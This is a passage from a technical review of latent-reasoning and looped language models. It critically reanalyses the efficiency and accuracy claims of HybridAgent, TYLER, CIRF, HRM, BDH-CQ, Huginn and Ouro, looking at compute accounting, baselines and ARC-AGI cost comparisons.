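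On mathematics, each agent is limited to 4,096 steps per problem, counting text and latent steps together. The limit is the same for both sides, but it keeps the text agents well short of full-length reasoning. For comparison, QwQ-32B used about 12,000 tokens per correct solution on an earlier AIME. The experiment therefore compares HybridAgent with fairly short text reasoning from newly trained base models, and a longer limit might help one side more than the other.

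### What HybridAgent saves

Zou and colleagues count each latent step as a full pass through the backbone, the same as a written token. This is the right rule, because otherwise a method could appear to save steps just by making them latent. They report 35.5% to 54.7% fewer total steps and answers 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast. The difference is larger in their estimates of the compute used to generate each answer, in trillions of FLOPs.

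| Backbone | Text agent | HybridAgent | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 51.2 | 13.9 | 3.7× |
| 8B | 62.5 | 17.2 | 3.6× |
| 14B | 66.9 | 25.1 | 2.7× |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the step counts. If every step takes one pass, 54.7% fewer steps should reduce compute by a factor of about 2.2, or slightly more because latent steps skip the output head, but the estimated reductions range from 2.7 to 3.7 times. By the 2N rule, 51.2 trillion FLOPs is also enough for about 6,400 steps of a 4-billion-parameter model, well above the 4,096 allowed on mathematics. The compute estimates and step counts probably come from different sets of questions.

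The savings are much smaller in the paper's mathematics experiment, which covers 560 problems from MATH-500 and the two AIME sets. At 8B, the text agent wrote 596 tokens per problem, while HybridAgent wrote 302 and took 170 latent steps, for a total of 472, or 21% fewer. At 14B, the totals were 497 and 467, a saving of 6%.

The compute estimates also leave out reading the question and the tool results, which both agents must do. During training on search tasks, each search returned up to ten snippets of 1,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. The 8B estimate for HybridAgent corresponds to only about 1,100 generated steps, so reading one full set of search results could take more compute than generating the answer. Including this compute would bring the two agents' estimates closer together.

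### Latent steps that are nearly words

HybridAgent clearly depends on the content of its latent steps, unlike Coconut on ProsQA. Zou and colleagues altered these steps on MATH-500 and got the following results, in per cent.

| Change to the latent steps | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Replace each with the nearest word embedding | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Replace each with the average latent vector | 53.6 | 58.4 |
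| Use the latent steps from another problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| Prevent latent mode, so the model reasons in text | 80.4 | 78.8 |

The swap with another problem is the best of these tests, for the reasons given earlier, and it lowers accuracy by about 40 points. Preventing latent mode is less informative. Doing so lowers the 14B model's accuracy by 9.4 points, but the separately trained text agent trails the unrestricted model by only 0.8, so most of that drop comes from forcing the model to work in a way it wasn't trained to.

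Replacing every latent vector with the embedding of the nearest word lowers the score by only 1 or 2 points. This is consistent with HybridAgent's training, in which each latent step learns to imitate the embedding of one word. Its latent reasoning is therefore close to text that the model never prints. The passages are mostly readable, with some errors. In one example, Wien's displacement law appears as "William's distance law".

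If each vector holds about one word's worth of content, HybridAgent must be saving steps by using shorter solutions, not by packing long passages into a few vectors. A text agent might learn to do the same, but the comparison lacks a control trained to write equally concise solutions. Such a control would also show whether the gains on web search require latent steps.

### TYLER: one setting for every method

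Three other papers from 2026 each follow a reporting rule that solves one problem with these comparisons. Lin and colleagues use the same backbone, prompt and decoding settings for all methods. In their method, TYLER, the model mostly writes text but can choose to insert a few latent vectors. There are three kinds of insertion, intended for planning, updating intermediate results and reusing standard procedures. Each insertion adds four or eight vectors, and reinforcement learning penalizes correct answers that use more than five insertions.

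TYLER and its text baselines share common settings, so it is easy to see that the relevant baseline is text trained with GRPO. The abstract highlights a 14.5-point gain over written CoT on SmolLM3-3B, but that text model had no extra training. Against text trained with GRPO on the same data, the lead is 5.6 points. With Qwen3-4B on GPQA-Diamond, TYLER beats plain CoT by 27.3 points, but text with GRPO also beats plain CoT by 23.7 points.

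Lin and colleagues also count latent vectors as tokens. On Qwen3-4B, TYLER uses 628 tokens per problem where plain CoT uses 1,050, and takes 6.9 seconds instead of 8.4. But the GRPO text model is about 0.3 seconds faster than TYLER. Five insertions add at most 40 vectors, so nearly all of the 628 tokens must be text, and reinforcement learning probably shortened the answers more than latent reasoning did. TYLER also produces its vectors by running the context through the model with a separate set of adapter weights, and the timing includes this computation but the token count does not.

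This rule does not account for chance, and Lin and colleagues report only one run with one random seed. On Qwen3-4B, TYLER beats GRPO on GPQA-Diamond by 3.5 points, or seven of the 198 questions, and a retrained model could easily differ by that much. TYLER's average score is higher on all three backbones, by 3.1 to 5.6 points, which is more persuasive. However, TYLER learns from the training solutions before its reinforcement learning, while the paper lists fine-tuning and GRPO as separate text baselines. A text model trained with both would be a closer match.

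### Latent Thought Flow: counting steps

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, measure efficiency by reasoning length, counting one written token or one latent step as one unit. Their method samples each latent vector from a learned distribution and lets the model decide when to stop. It trains the model to sample a chain of *T* steps with probability proportional to

*V* × exp(−0.03*T*),

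where *V* measures the quality of the resulting answer. A correct short chain is therefore more likely than an equally good long one, but the model keeps several good chains instead of settling on the best.

Reasoning length doesn't depend on hardware or software, and it is a fair approximation of the FLOPs spent on generated steps. It works less well when the chains are very short, because the model also has to read the whole question. On GSM8K with a 1B Llama, Latent Thought Flow uses 3.34 steps and the best earlier method uses 3.69, so a 9% reduction in reasoning length saves about a third of a step.

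The measure also omits the extra computation that sampling requires. When the model draws ten chains instead of one, average accuracy over three datasets rises from 59.7% to 62.1%, while the reported length rises only from 1.91 to 1.93 steps. This length is evidently an average per chain, so ten chains take about 19 steps in total, or about ten times the latent computation of one chain.

A weak text baseline distorts the comparison however length is measured. Latent Thought Flow compares fine-tuned latent models with a written-CoT baseline that is only prompted. With an 8B Llama, that baseline scores 19.2% on GSM8K, while a fine-tuned text model of the same size reached 71.7% in the SIM-CoT experiments. Latent Thought Flow's own score of 53.1% is 33.9 points above the prompted baseline but 18.6 points below the fine-tuned model.

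The length of the text baseline's outputs is also suspicious. They average between 120 and 122 tokens on every dataset and backbone, including a DeepSeek model trained for long reasoning. A limit on output length would produce this pattern and would cut off many solutions before the answer. Zou, Huang and colleagues average their results over five seeds, which makes the estimates precise but doesn't correct for a poor baseline.

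### CIRF: rerunning the baselines

In *CIRF*, Lee, Shen and colleagues (2026) train and time the competing methods themselves, using released code. CIRF replaces each step of a written solution with one of a small set of new symbols, which come to represent operations such as addition or choosing an answer. The model can write a short result after each symbol, so CIRF is as much a compressed written code as a latent method. Training can process all positions in parallel.

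Running everything on the same hardware and data allows direct comparisons of accuracy and time. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

| Method | GSM8K, % | Seconds | MATH-500, % | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.7 | 0.26 | 16.4 | 0.26 |
| Written CoT | 90.7 | 4.83 | 34.9 | 9.79 |
| CODI | 33.0 | 0.50 | 18.1 | 0.54 |
| CIRF | 71.2 | 0.84 | 28.3 | 1.48 |

CIRF is nearly six times as fast as written CoT on GSM8K but 19.5 points less accurate, which could be a useful trade-off for some purposes. The accuracy gap looks smaller on MATH-500, but Lee and colleagues limit the baselines to 512 tokens there. In the HybridAgent experiments, a fine-tuned text model of the same size scored 78.2% on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 steps and access to Python. The text baseline's 34.9% in the CIRF comparison mostly reflects the short limit.

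A method may also perform below its best when it is rerun. In Lee and colleagues' runs, CODI scored 8.5% on GSM8K with an 8B Llama, below the 12.5% for direct answers. In the SIM-CoT experiments, it scored about 61% on a Llama model of that size. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues trained on about 38,000 problems from five datasets, only 7,473 of them from GSM8K, whereas CODI's earlier results came from the 386,000 problems of GSM8K-Aug. The conditions were equal in Lee and colleagues' comparison, but CODI had far less arithmetic to learn from than in those earlier experiments. Their paper also reports CODI's score on Qwen3-8B inconsistently, as 25.5% in the text and 33.0% in the full results.

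### An effect that disappeared after instruction tuning

A gain on a base model may not survive instruction tuning. The Full-bandwidth Transformer study of August 2026 found shorter reasoning on MATH-500 with a 1-billion-parameter base model, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning. The study also did not compare the model with a larger ordinary one, so it doesn't answer nostalgebraist's objection that the extra computation might have done more good in a bigger transformer.

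## Small puzzle solvers compared with frontier language models

Most of the comparisons so far at least gave both methods the same backbone. The most publicized claims for latent reasoning lack even that control. They compare a tiny model, trained on one kind of puzzle, with a general-purpose language model. In 2025 a latent model with 27 million parameters appeared to beat OpenAI's o3-mini on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, and in 2026 one with 150 million appeared to come close to GPT-5.6 Luna at an eleventh of the cost. The first model's lead disappears on hidden puzzles, and the second result depends on calculating the two models' costs in different ways.

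### Two attempts at an unfamiliar rule

Each ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of colored grids, usually three, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid, and must get every cell right. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski et al., 2026) describes a task in which the input has two panels separated by a gray column, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both panels. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop et al., 2026) reports that every task has its own rule and that solvers get two attempts at each test grid. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

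Anyone can download the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, keeps other tasks hidden and tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of them. The language-model scores on its main leaderboard come from that set. In its testing policy, ARC Prize notes that the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are easier and treats a gap of up to 10 points between the two sets as acceptable. Comparing one model's score on the public tasks with another's leaderboard score therefore favors the first model.

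### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, compared a small puzzle solver, HRM, with frontier language models. HRM has 27 million parameters and writes no intermediate text. It consists mainly of two small transformer networks, one of which updates more often than the other. The whole model runs up to 16 times on the same puzzle and carries its hidden state from one pass to the next. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, calculates that this gives HRM an effective depth of 384 layers. During training, HRM gets feedback on its answer after every pass.

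HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Wang and colleagues compared this with leaderboard scores of 34.5% for o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Claude 3.7, and emphasized that HRM learned from only about 1,000 examples. But those examples included the demonstration pairs from the evaluation tasks, though not the answers to the test grids. Wang and colleagues also rotated, flipped and recolored the puzzles to make many variants. At test time, HRM answered 1,000 variants of each test grid and submitted the two most common answers.

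### What the retest found

The most useful evidence on HRM comes from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which retested the model on 100 hidden tasks and changed its parts one at a time. HRM scored 32% on the hidden tasks and o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. The standard error of HRM's score alone is 4.7 points, so the two models are about level. ARC Prize called the result impressive for such a small model and found no sign of severe overfitting to the public tasks. But stronger text models were available by then, such as o3 (high), which scored 60.8% in ARC Prize's mid-2025 survey, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

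HRM's two-speed architecture contributed little to its accuracy. When ARC Prize replaced it with an ordinary, untuned transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system, accuracy came within about 5 points of HRM's. HRM also used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues had reported that HRM scored more than twice as high as a same-size transformer, but the two models differed in both architecture and the use of adaptive repetition.

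Repeated refinement mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. As with Coconut on ProsQA, most of this apparent gain from latent thinking came from the training procedure. A model trained with up to 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Jolicoeur-Martineau puts the total gain from repeated passes at 20 points, from 19% to 39%, so extra passes at test time probably account for about 5 points or less. Wang and colleagues also found that more computation at test time barely helped on ARC-AGI.

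HRM also needed the puzzle variants, though far fewer than 1,000 per task. Training with 300 gave nearly the best accuracy, and even 30 came close. Using fewer variants in the final vote lowered accuracy less than using fewer in training.

ARC Prize then trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs from the 400 evaluation tasks and variants of those pairs, leaving out 560 other tasks. HRM still scored 31%, compared with about 41% when the other tasks were included. Most of its ability therefore came from learning the particular puzzles on the test.

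When HRM answers, it receives the test grid and a learned identifier for the puzzle but not the demonstrations, so it must have stored the rule in its weights during training. It can't attempt a new puzzle without first being trained on that puzzle's demonstrations. A language model receives the demonstrations in its prompt and answers without any change to its weights, so the published comparison gave the two models different tasks.

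### Smaller models and older rivals

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), whose core network has 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which according to the abstract beats most language models while using less than 0.01% of their parameters. The 7 million figure excludes the table of puzzle identifiers. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, a blog post about a competing model, estimates that TRM trains more than 300 million parameters in total. That would be about 0.04% of the size of DeepSeek-R1, one of the language models in the comparison, which is still tiny but more than four times the abstract's 0.01% limit.

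TRM also chooses its answer by voting over its predictions for many variants of each test grid. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) found that this voting accounts for a substantial part of TRM's score.

The language models in these comparisons are badly out of date. In October 2026, *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper on looped models, still used DeepSeek-R1 at 15.8% and Claude 3.7 at 28.6% as examples of text reasoning on ARC-AGI-1. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and several Gemini 4 models at 98.5%. Small latent models can no longer be said to beat frontier models on accuracy, so the debate is now about cost.

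### BDH-CQ learns from the demonstrations

BDH-CQ, from the company Pathway, avoids HRM's main limitation. Engdahl and colleagues did not train it on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations, and its weights stay fixed at test time, so it has to infer each rule from the examples it is given, as a language model does. It reads the demonstrations one after another and updates a recurrent memory, then refines its answer in a latent workspace before decoding the grid.

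BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters. It solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks in two attempts, or 29.5% (95% confidence interval 25.2% to 34.2%). It was trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, four other public collections of ARC-style puzzles and a private collection. Pathway (2026) describes the model as specialized for this kind of visual reasoning.

The evidence that latent computation at test time helps is better here than in HRM's case. Engdahl and colleagues varied the amount of latent reasoning during training, then ran the model at three settings. Accuracy rose from 21% at the lowest setting to 27% and then 29.5%, while the lowest setting cost only 22% less than the highest. The highest setting solved 34 more tasks than the lowest, a difference of nearly three standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent.

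Controlled puzzles from Engdahl and colleagues also show where the model fails. In one family, it has to sort colored bars by height after demonstrations with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect with up to five bars, but got 29 of 36 outputs right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and only 1 of 24 with eight. In a separate eight-bar test, adding a demonstration with eight bars raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. The failures on longer puzzles therefore come partly from difficulty generalizing beyond the demonstrated lengths, but the model still got almost half the outputs wrong even with that demonstration. A text model could write down one bar at a time, which might help, but the researchers did not test one on these puzzles.

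Nobody has reported a score for BDH-CQ on the hidden set. ARC Prize verifies only open-source submissions, and Pathway keeps the model's dimensions, exact update rules and full training recipe proprietary. Two outside evaluators reproduced the public score without access to the weights, but both are co-authors of the paper. Pathway's press release (2026) also reports a replication by Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer, and lists him among the company's investors and advisors. These checks make the public score credible, but they don't test the model on hidden tasks. If it lost as many points on those tasks as HRM did, it would score about 20%.

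### How BDH-CQ became eleven times cheaper

Engdahl and colleagues calculated their own cost from hardware time. BDH-CQ takes about 0.85 seconds per task on an H200 chip, which they price at $3 an hour:

0.85 / 3,600 × $3 ≈ $0.0007.

For the other systems they used the leaderboard's figures, which they warn may be hardware estimates or API prices. ARC Prize's policy is to use retail prices, so the figure for GPT-5.6 Luna is what a customer would pay OpenAI. That price can include profit, idle capacity and the cost of developing the model, none of which is included in BDH-CQ's figure.

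On the leaderboard, Luna at its "Low" reasoning setting scored 34.2% at $0.040 per task, about 57 times BDH-CQ's cost. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80% on July 30, 2026, which reduces the cost per task to $0.008 and the ratio to 11. BDH-CQ's efficiency did not change, so most of the original ratio depended on OpenAI's pricing. ARC Prize also lists a new version of Luna dated July 30, so the lower price may not apply to the model that scored 34.2%. The new version scored 90.7%, presumably at a higher reasoning setting.

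BDH-CQ's cost is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues report the same 118 correct tasks at the "standard" setting for $0.00265 each, nearly four times the headline figure, and don't explain the difference. At that rate, BDH-CQ would cost about a third as much as Luna after the price cut.

The table shows how much the costs depend on what they include. The 28-million-parameter transformer is the model from *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, and its cost per task is the reported total of about $2 divided by 400 tasks.

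| System | ARC-AGI-1 score, % | Test set | Cost per task | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 32 | hidden | $1.48 | training and inference |
| o3 (high) | 60.8 | hidden | $0.50 | retail price |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3 | hidden | $0.037 | retail price |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (Low), after price cut | 34.2 | hidden | $0.008 | retail price |
| 28M transformer | 27.5 | public | $0.005 | training and inference |
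| BDH-CQ | 29.5 | public | $0.0007 | hardware time for inference |

HRM scored about the same as Gemini 2.5 Flash but cost 40 times as much per task, because it had to train on the puzzles before answering them. BDH-CQ also had to train, but its cost figure excludes training. Excluding it is reasonable for a model that will answer millions of questions, as long as the comparison also lists the cost of training the model for the one task it can do.

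Counting FLOPs would avoid the problem of profit margins, but outsiders can't do this for a commercial model of unknown size. An open model would make a better comparison. According to The Decoder, the company Poetiq claims that its system built on the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored over 40% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks for less than a cent per task. The systems being compared are still very different, but both scores come from public tasks and anyone could measure the underlying model's hardware time.

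### Specialists against generalists

HRM and BDH-CQ differ from the language models in architecture, size, training data and purpose, as well as in whether they write out their reasoning. A puzzle solver can use all its parameters for colored grids, while a language model also needs parameters for tasks such as translating French and fixing software. If the puzzle solver costs less to run, latent reasoning could be the reason, but so could specialization.

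The general models may also have had some preparation for these puzzles. The Decoder reports that AI labs are tuning their systems for ARC's logic, and Chollet and colleagues warn of new forms of contamination from training data. Nobody outside the labs knows how much practice the models have had.

HRM has no visible advantage when compared with other systems designed for the same puzzles. NVARC, the winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition, builds on an earlier system that also trains on each task's demonstrations at test time. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 per task, while HRM scored 2% at $1.68. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden sets were different and the competition did not match model sizes.

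The 28-million-parameter transformer is the closest to an ordinary baseline. It has four layers and no recurrence, and it was trained from scratch in two hours on the public training and evaluation puzzles, without the evaluation answers. It scored 27.5%, only eight tasks fewer than BDH-CQ, though BDH-CQ was not trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstrations. HRM's public score is about 13 points higher than the transformer's, but HRM used far more training compute and a much larger table of puzzle identifiers. Because the transformer answers directly, it can help measure what latent computation adds to direct answering, but not how latent computation compares with written reasoning.

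These experiments show that a small network can solve a fair share of ARC-AGI-1 without writing any reasoning. Sudoku provides stronger evidence that repeated latent computation can help. Wang and colleagues trained HRM and an ordinary transformer of the same size on the same 3.8 million puzzles. HRM solved nearly all of the difficult test puzzles, while the transformer solved 16.9%. However, the two models did not use equal compute, and the transformer again could not write intermediate steps.

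The missing baseline is a text-reasoning model of the same size, trained on the same puzzles to write out its reasoning before its answer. For BDH-CQ, this would be a 150-million-parameter model trained on the same collection of ARC-style tasks. Building it would take some work because the puzzles are grids with no written solutions. Researchers could have a larger model write solutions and keep those that lead to the right grid, or use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. They could approximate the experiment with public puzzle collections, but only Pathway can run it with BDH-CQ's exact training data.

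## Huginn and Ouro: looped models compared at equal parameter count

Huginn and Ouro are general language models, so unlike HRM and BDH-CQ, they can take the same tests as ordinary ones. Both papers report that these looped models match or beat larger ordinary ones. But the comparisons measure size by stored parameters, and looping saves storage but not computation. Huginn stores 3.5 billion parameters but at its usual setting uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion. The larger Ouro model stores 2.6 billion and uses as much compute as an ordinary model with about 10 billion.

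### How Huginn loops

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn two opening layers, a repeating block of four layers and two closing layers. On each loop, the block receives its own previous output, or random numbers on the first loop. It also receives the output of the opening layers every time, which keeps the process stable. With *r* loops, each token passes through 2 + 4*r* + 2 layers, or 132 layers at 32 loops.

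During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random for each small batch of text. The average was about 32, with most draws lower and a few much higher. To save memory, they sent gradients back through only the last eight loops. Arike expects this to keep the model from learning complex hidden plans, since training never directly adjusts what the earlier loops do.

A user can fix the number of loops or apply a stopping rule. Under the rule, the model computes its next-token probabilities after every loop and stops when they have barely changed since the previous loop (a KL divergence below 0.0005). On GSM8K, this lowers accuracy by about two points, from 46.6%. The check requires running the model's final layers and output head after every loop. Based on the parameter counts, this increases the compute per loop by more than half, so the rule saves compute only if it removes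 a large share of the loops.

### How Ouro loops

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a project led from ByteDance and several universities. Ouro runs its whole stack of layers four times. The stack has 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter version and 48 in the 2.6-billion version. Zhu and colleagues started with eight loops, but training was unstable, so they switched to four after 3 trillion of the 7.7 trillion training tokens. They made the larger model by duplicating the layers of the smaller one partway through training.

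After each loop, a small gate gives a probability λ of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop *n* is

1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ),

and the model stops once this passes a threshold that the user sets. If the gate gives 0.2 and then 0.5, the total after two loops is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. On MMLU, stopping after 2.5 loops on average gave 66% accuracy, compared with 67% for all four loops. The main comparisons with other models use all four.

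### Scores by number of loops

Here are Huginn's scores, in per cent, on three multiple-choice tests where guessing gives 25%. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions and is unrelated to ARC-AGI. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Huginn | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 loops | 28.0 | 43.5 | 23.4 |
| 8 loops | 35.2 | 58.5 | 25.3 |
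| 16 loops | 37.7 | 64.7 | 31.3 |
| 32 loops | 38.2 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Going from 16 loops to 32 nearly doubles the compute and adds at most half a point. A table in the first version of the paper showed the HellaSwag score rising from 48.7% at 16 loops to 65.2% at 32, but it probably mixed raw scores with scores adjusted for answer length. The final version corrects the table.

Huginn needs more loops on GSM8K. It solves almost no problems with one or four loops, but 42.1% with 32 loops and written CoT. A version with averaged weights scores 46.9% at 32 loops and 47.2% at 64, so accuracy barely improves after 32 loops.

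Ouro also improves up to the depth it was trained for. The Thinking versions in this table are fine-tuned to write long reasoning before they answer.

| Loops | Ouro-2.6B, MMLU | Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 25.0 | 40.7 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 46.3 | 50.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 38.0 | 24.3 |

Accuracy mostly falls beyond four loops, and the larger model loses half its AIME score by the eighth loop. So neither model, at least as trained, can solve harder problems just by running more loops.

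### What 192 layer applications cost

Ouro's vectors have 2,048 numbers, so by Kaplan and colleagues' formula each layer has about 50 million parameters. The 48 layers of the larger model therefore store about 2.4 billion, and the embeddings make up the rest. Four loops apply those layers 192 times:

192 × 50 million ≈ 9.7 billion parameters per token, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs.

An ordinary model of the same width with 192 separate layers would do the same amount of arithmetic as Ouro. At two bytes per weight, it would need about 20 GB to store its weights, while Ouro needs about 5 GB.

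The KV cache still grows with each loop, because the vectors entering a layer differ each time, and so do the keys and values. Each layer application stores 2 × 2,048 numbers per token, or 8 KB, so 192 applications store 1.6 MB per token. The cache for a single text of 4,096 tokens therefore takes 6.4 GB, more than the model's weights.

The same arithmetic applies to the other models. Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters in its repeated block and 1.5 billion in its other layers, so a forward pass with 32 loops uses about 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 ≈ 50 billion parameters, counting the repeated block once per loop.

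| Model | Stored parameters | Layer applications per token | Parameters applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 132 | about 50 billion |
| Ouro-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 96 | about 5 billion |
| Ouro-2.6B | 2.6 billion | 192 | about 10 billion |

Zhu and colleagues claim that their Ouro models match ordinary ones with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and call this a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency. That is a fair description of storage, but each Ouro model uses about a quarter more compute per token than the ordinary model it is supposed to match. Even Gemma 3, the 12-billion-parameter model in the abstract's boldest comparison, applies only about a fifth more parameters per token than Ouro-2.6B.

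Geiping and colleagues are open about how much compute Huginn uses. In the abstract of their first version, they mention a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters, and they estimate that training used about as much compute as a 32-billion-parameter model would. The training figure is lower because most loops had no backward pass. On one type of Nvidia card, Huginn with 32 loops generated 201 tokens per second, compared with 917 for OLMo-7B and 283 per card for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They had not optimized their code, but Huginn is plainly slow for a 3.5-billion-parameter model.

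Sharing the key-value cache between loops can save much of the memory, but it doesn't reduce the FLOPs. Huginn scored 47.1% on GSM8K with room for only four loops' keys and values, against 46.6% with the full cache. The findings for Ouro conflict. It lost 0.1 points on GSM8K and 2 on MATH-500 when Zhu and colleagues kept only the last loop's cache while generating text. *FlashLoop* (2026) tested the same shortcut on four Ouro models and found average losses of 1.3 to 2 points. But in *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026), Ouro's GSM8K accuracy collapsed when all four loops shared one slot. A likely reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues shared the cache only while generating, and Ouro lost more than 10 points when they shared it while reading the prompt.

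### Huginn's rivals and its training data

The GSM8K scores below are without a chat template, as for the other models, and count any correct final number.

| Model | Training tokens | GSM8K | GSM8K with CoT prompt | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 0.3 trillion | 4.6 | 4.6 | 24.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2.5 trillion | 4.1 | 7.3 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-7B, July 2024 | 2.75 trillion | 28.7 | 28.9 | 50.2 |
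| OLMo-2-7B | 4 trillion | 66.8 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B, early checkpoint | 0.8 trillion | 28.5 | 32.4 | 59.5 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 0.8 trillion | 28.2 | 34.6 | 31.4 |

Huginn easily beats Pythia and the first OLMo at mathematics, but those were old models with little mathematical training. Huginn's training mix leaned heavily towards code and mathematics and included instruction data, and the team lacked the resources to test other mixes. The July 2024 OLMo has the same number of parameters as the first one and scores four times as high with a CoT prompt, so changes in data and training can matter as much as anything in this table. According to Arike, Llama 1 7B, which the paper leaves out of its comparison, would clearly beat Huginn on general knowledge and clearly lose to it on GSM8K. One would expect both results from the training data alone.

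The final version of the paper added the most useful baseline, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint trained on the same number of tokens as Huginn and with about the same compute. Huginn scores 2 points higher on GSM8K and 5 points higher on each of two coding tests, but 28 points lower on MMLU and 15 lower on HellaSwag. The two models' training data differ so much that the comparison can't show how much looping helped or hurt.

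The paper also lists newer models and says that most of them used 10 to 15 times as much compute. Its figures don't support this. Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on 18 trillion tokens, and 1.5 billion × 18 trillion is about the same as Huginn's 32 billion × 0.8 trillion. With roughly equal training compute, Qwen scores 67.1% on GSM8K with CoT, against Huginn's 42.1% with its chat template. Qwen also applies about a thirtieth as many parameters per token. But it had more data, and possibly better data, so this is not a clean test of looping either.

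### Why the OLMo models seem to gain nothing from CoT

Arike found it odd that the larger OLMo models in these results score about the same on GSM8K with and without CoT, even though GPT-2 gained 26 points from CoT in the Coconut experiments. nostalgebraist had tentatively read Huginn's larger gain from CoT as a sign that looping makes written reasoning more useful.

The column without CoT probably includes written reasoning too. According to the final version, that test gives the model five worked examples, and the standard GSM8K examples in the team's evaluation software contain full written solutions. A model that imitates them will write out its steps. This would also explain why OLMo-2-7B scored 66.8% "without" CoT, when an 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned to answer directly scored only 39.5% in the SIM-CoT experiments.

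In the appendix results for newer models, Huginn's gain is no longer the larger one. Llama-3.1-8B rises from 25.7% to 56.8% with the CoT prompt, while the averaged version of Huginn rises from 30.2% to 46.9%. The first score in each pair is from a test with no examples, so some of each gain comes from having examples at all.

### A twin without loops

The fairest test in the Huginn paper compares Huginn with a model that has the same parameter count, data and settings but passes through the middle block only once. Geiping and colleagues stopped training this model at 180 billion tokens and compared it with Huginn at the same point in training.

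| After 180 billion tokens | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | SciQ | GSM8K with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin without loops | 27.0 | 37.3 | 73.2 | 2.2 |
| Huginn, 32 loops | 29.2 | 48.8 | 80.6 | 10.2 |
| Huginn, 1 loop | 23.7 | 29.2 | 54.1 | 0.2 |

Since the data are the same, looping must be responsible for Huginn's lead over the twin. The last row shows that Huginn with one loop does much worse than a model trained for one, so comparing 32 loops with one in the same model exaggerates what looping adds. On HellaSwag, Huginn with 32 loops scores 19.6 points higher than Huginn with one loop, but only 11.5 points higher than the twin.

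Huginn and its twin are matched on parameters and training tokens, but Huginn used roughly nine times as much compute in training and uses about 15 times as much per token at inference. With Huginn's training compute, the twin could have been several times larger or trained on far more text. Zhu and colleagues did compare small looped models with ordinary models that had as many separate layers as the looped models applied in total, counting repeats. The ordinary models had higher average benchmark scores in every run.

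### Ouro's rivals and the MATH-500 scores

Ouro has stronger and more recent rivals than Huginn. These are scores for base models, in per cent.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 67.4 | 78.9 | 82.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2 | 72.9 | 59.6 | 77.4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 74.6 | 81.6 | 90.9 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 83.1 | 62.3 | 84.8 |

Ouro-1.4B beats Qwen3-4B on four of the paper's 12 tests, and Ouro-2.6B beats Qwen3-8B on six, which is respectable for models with about a fifth as many training tokens. By far the largest leads are on MATH-500, but they are also the least reliable. *FlashLoop* reran the Ouro models and got nearly the same GSM8K scores, but on MATH-500 the smaller model scored 65.8% and the larger only 52.2%. Zhu and colleagues used their own software for MATH-500, and some of their baseline scores look wrong. For instance,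 Gemma 3 1B gets 41.0% on MATH-500 but 2.1% on GSM8K, which is much easier.

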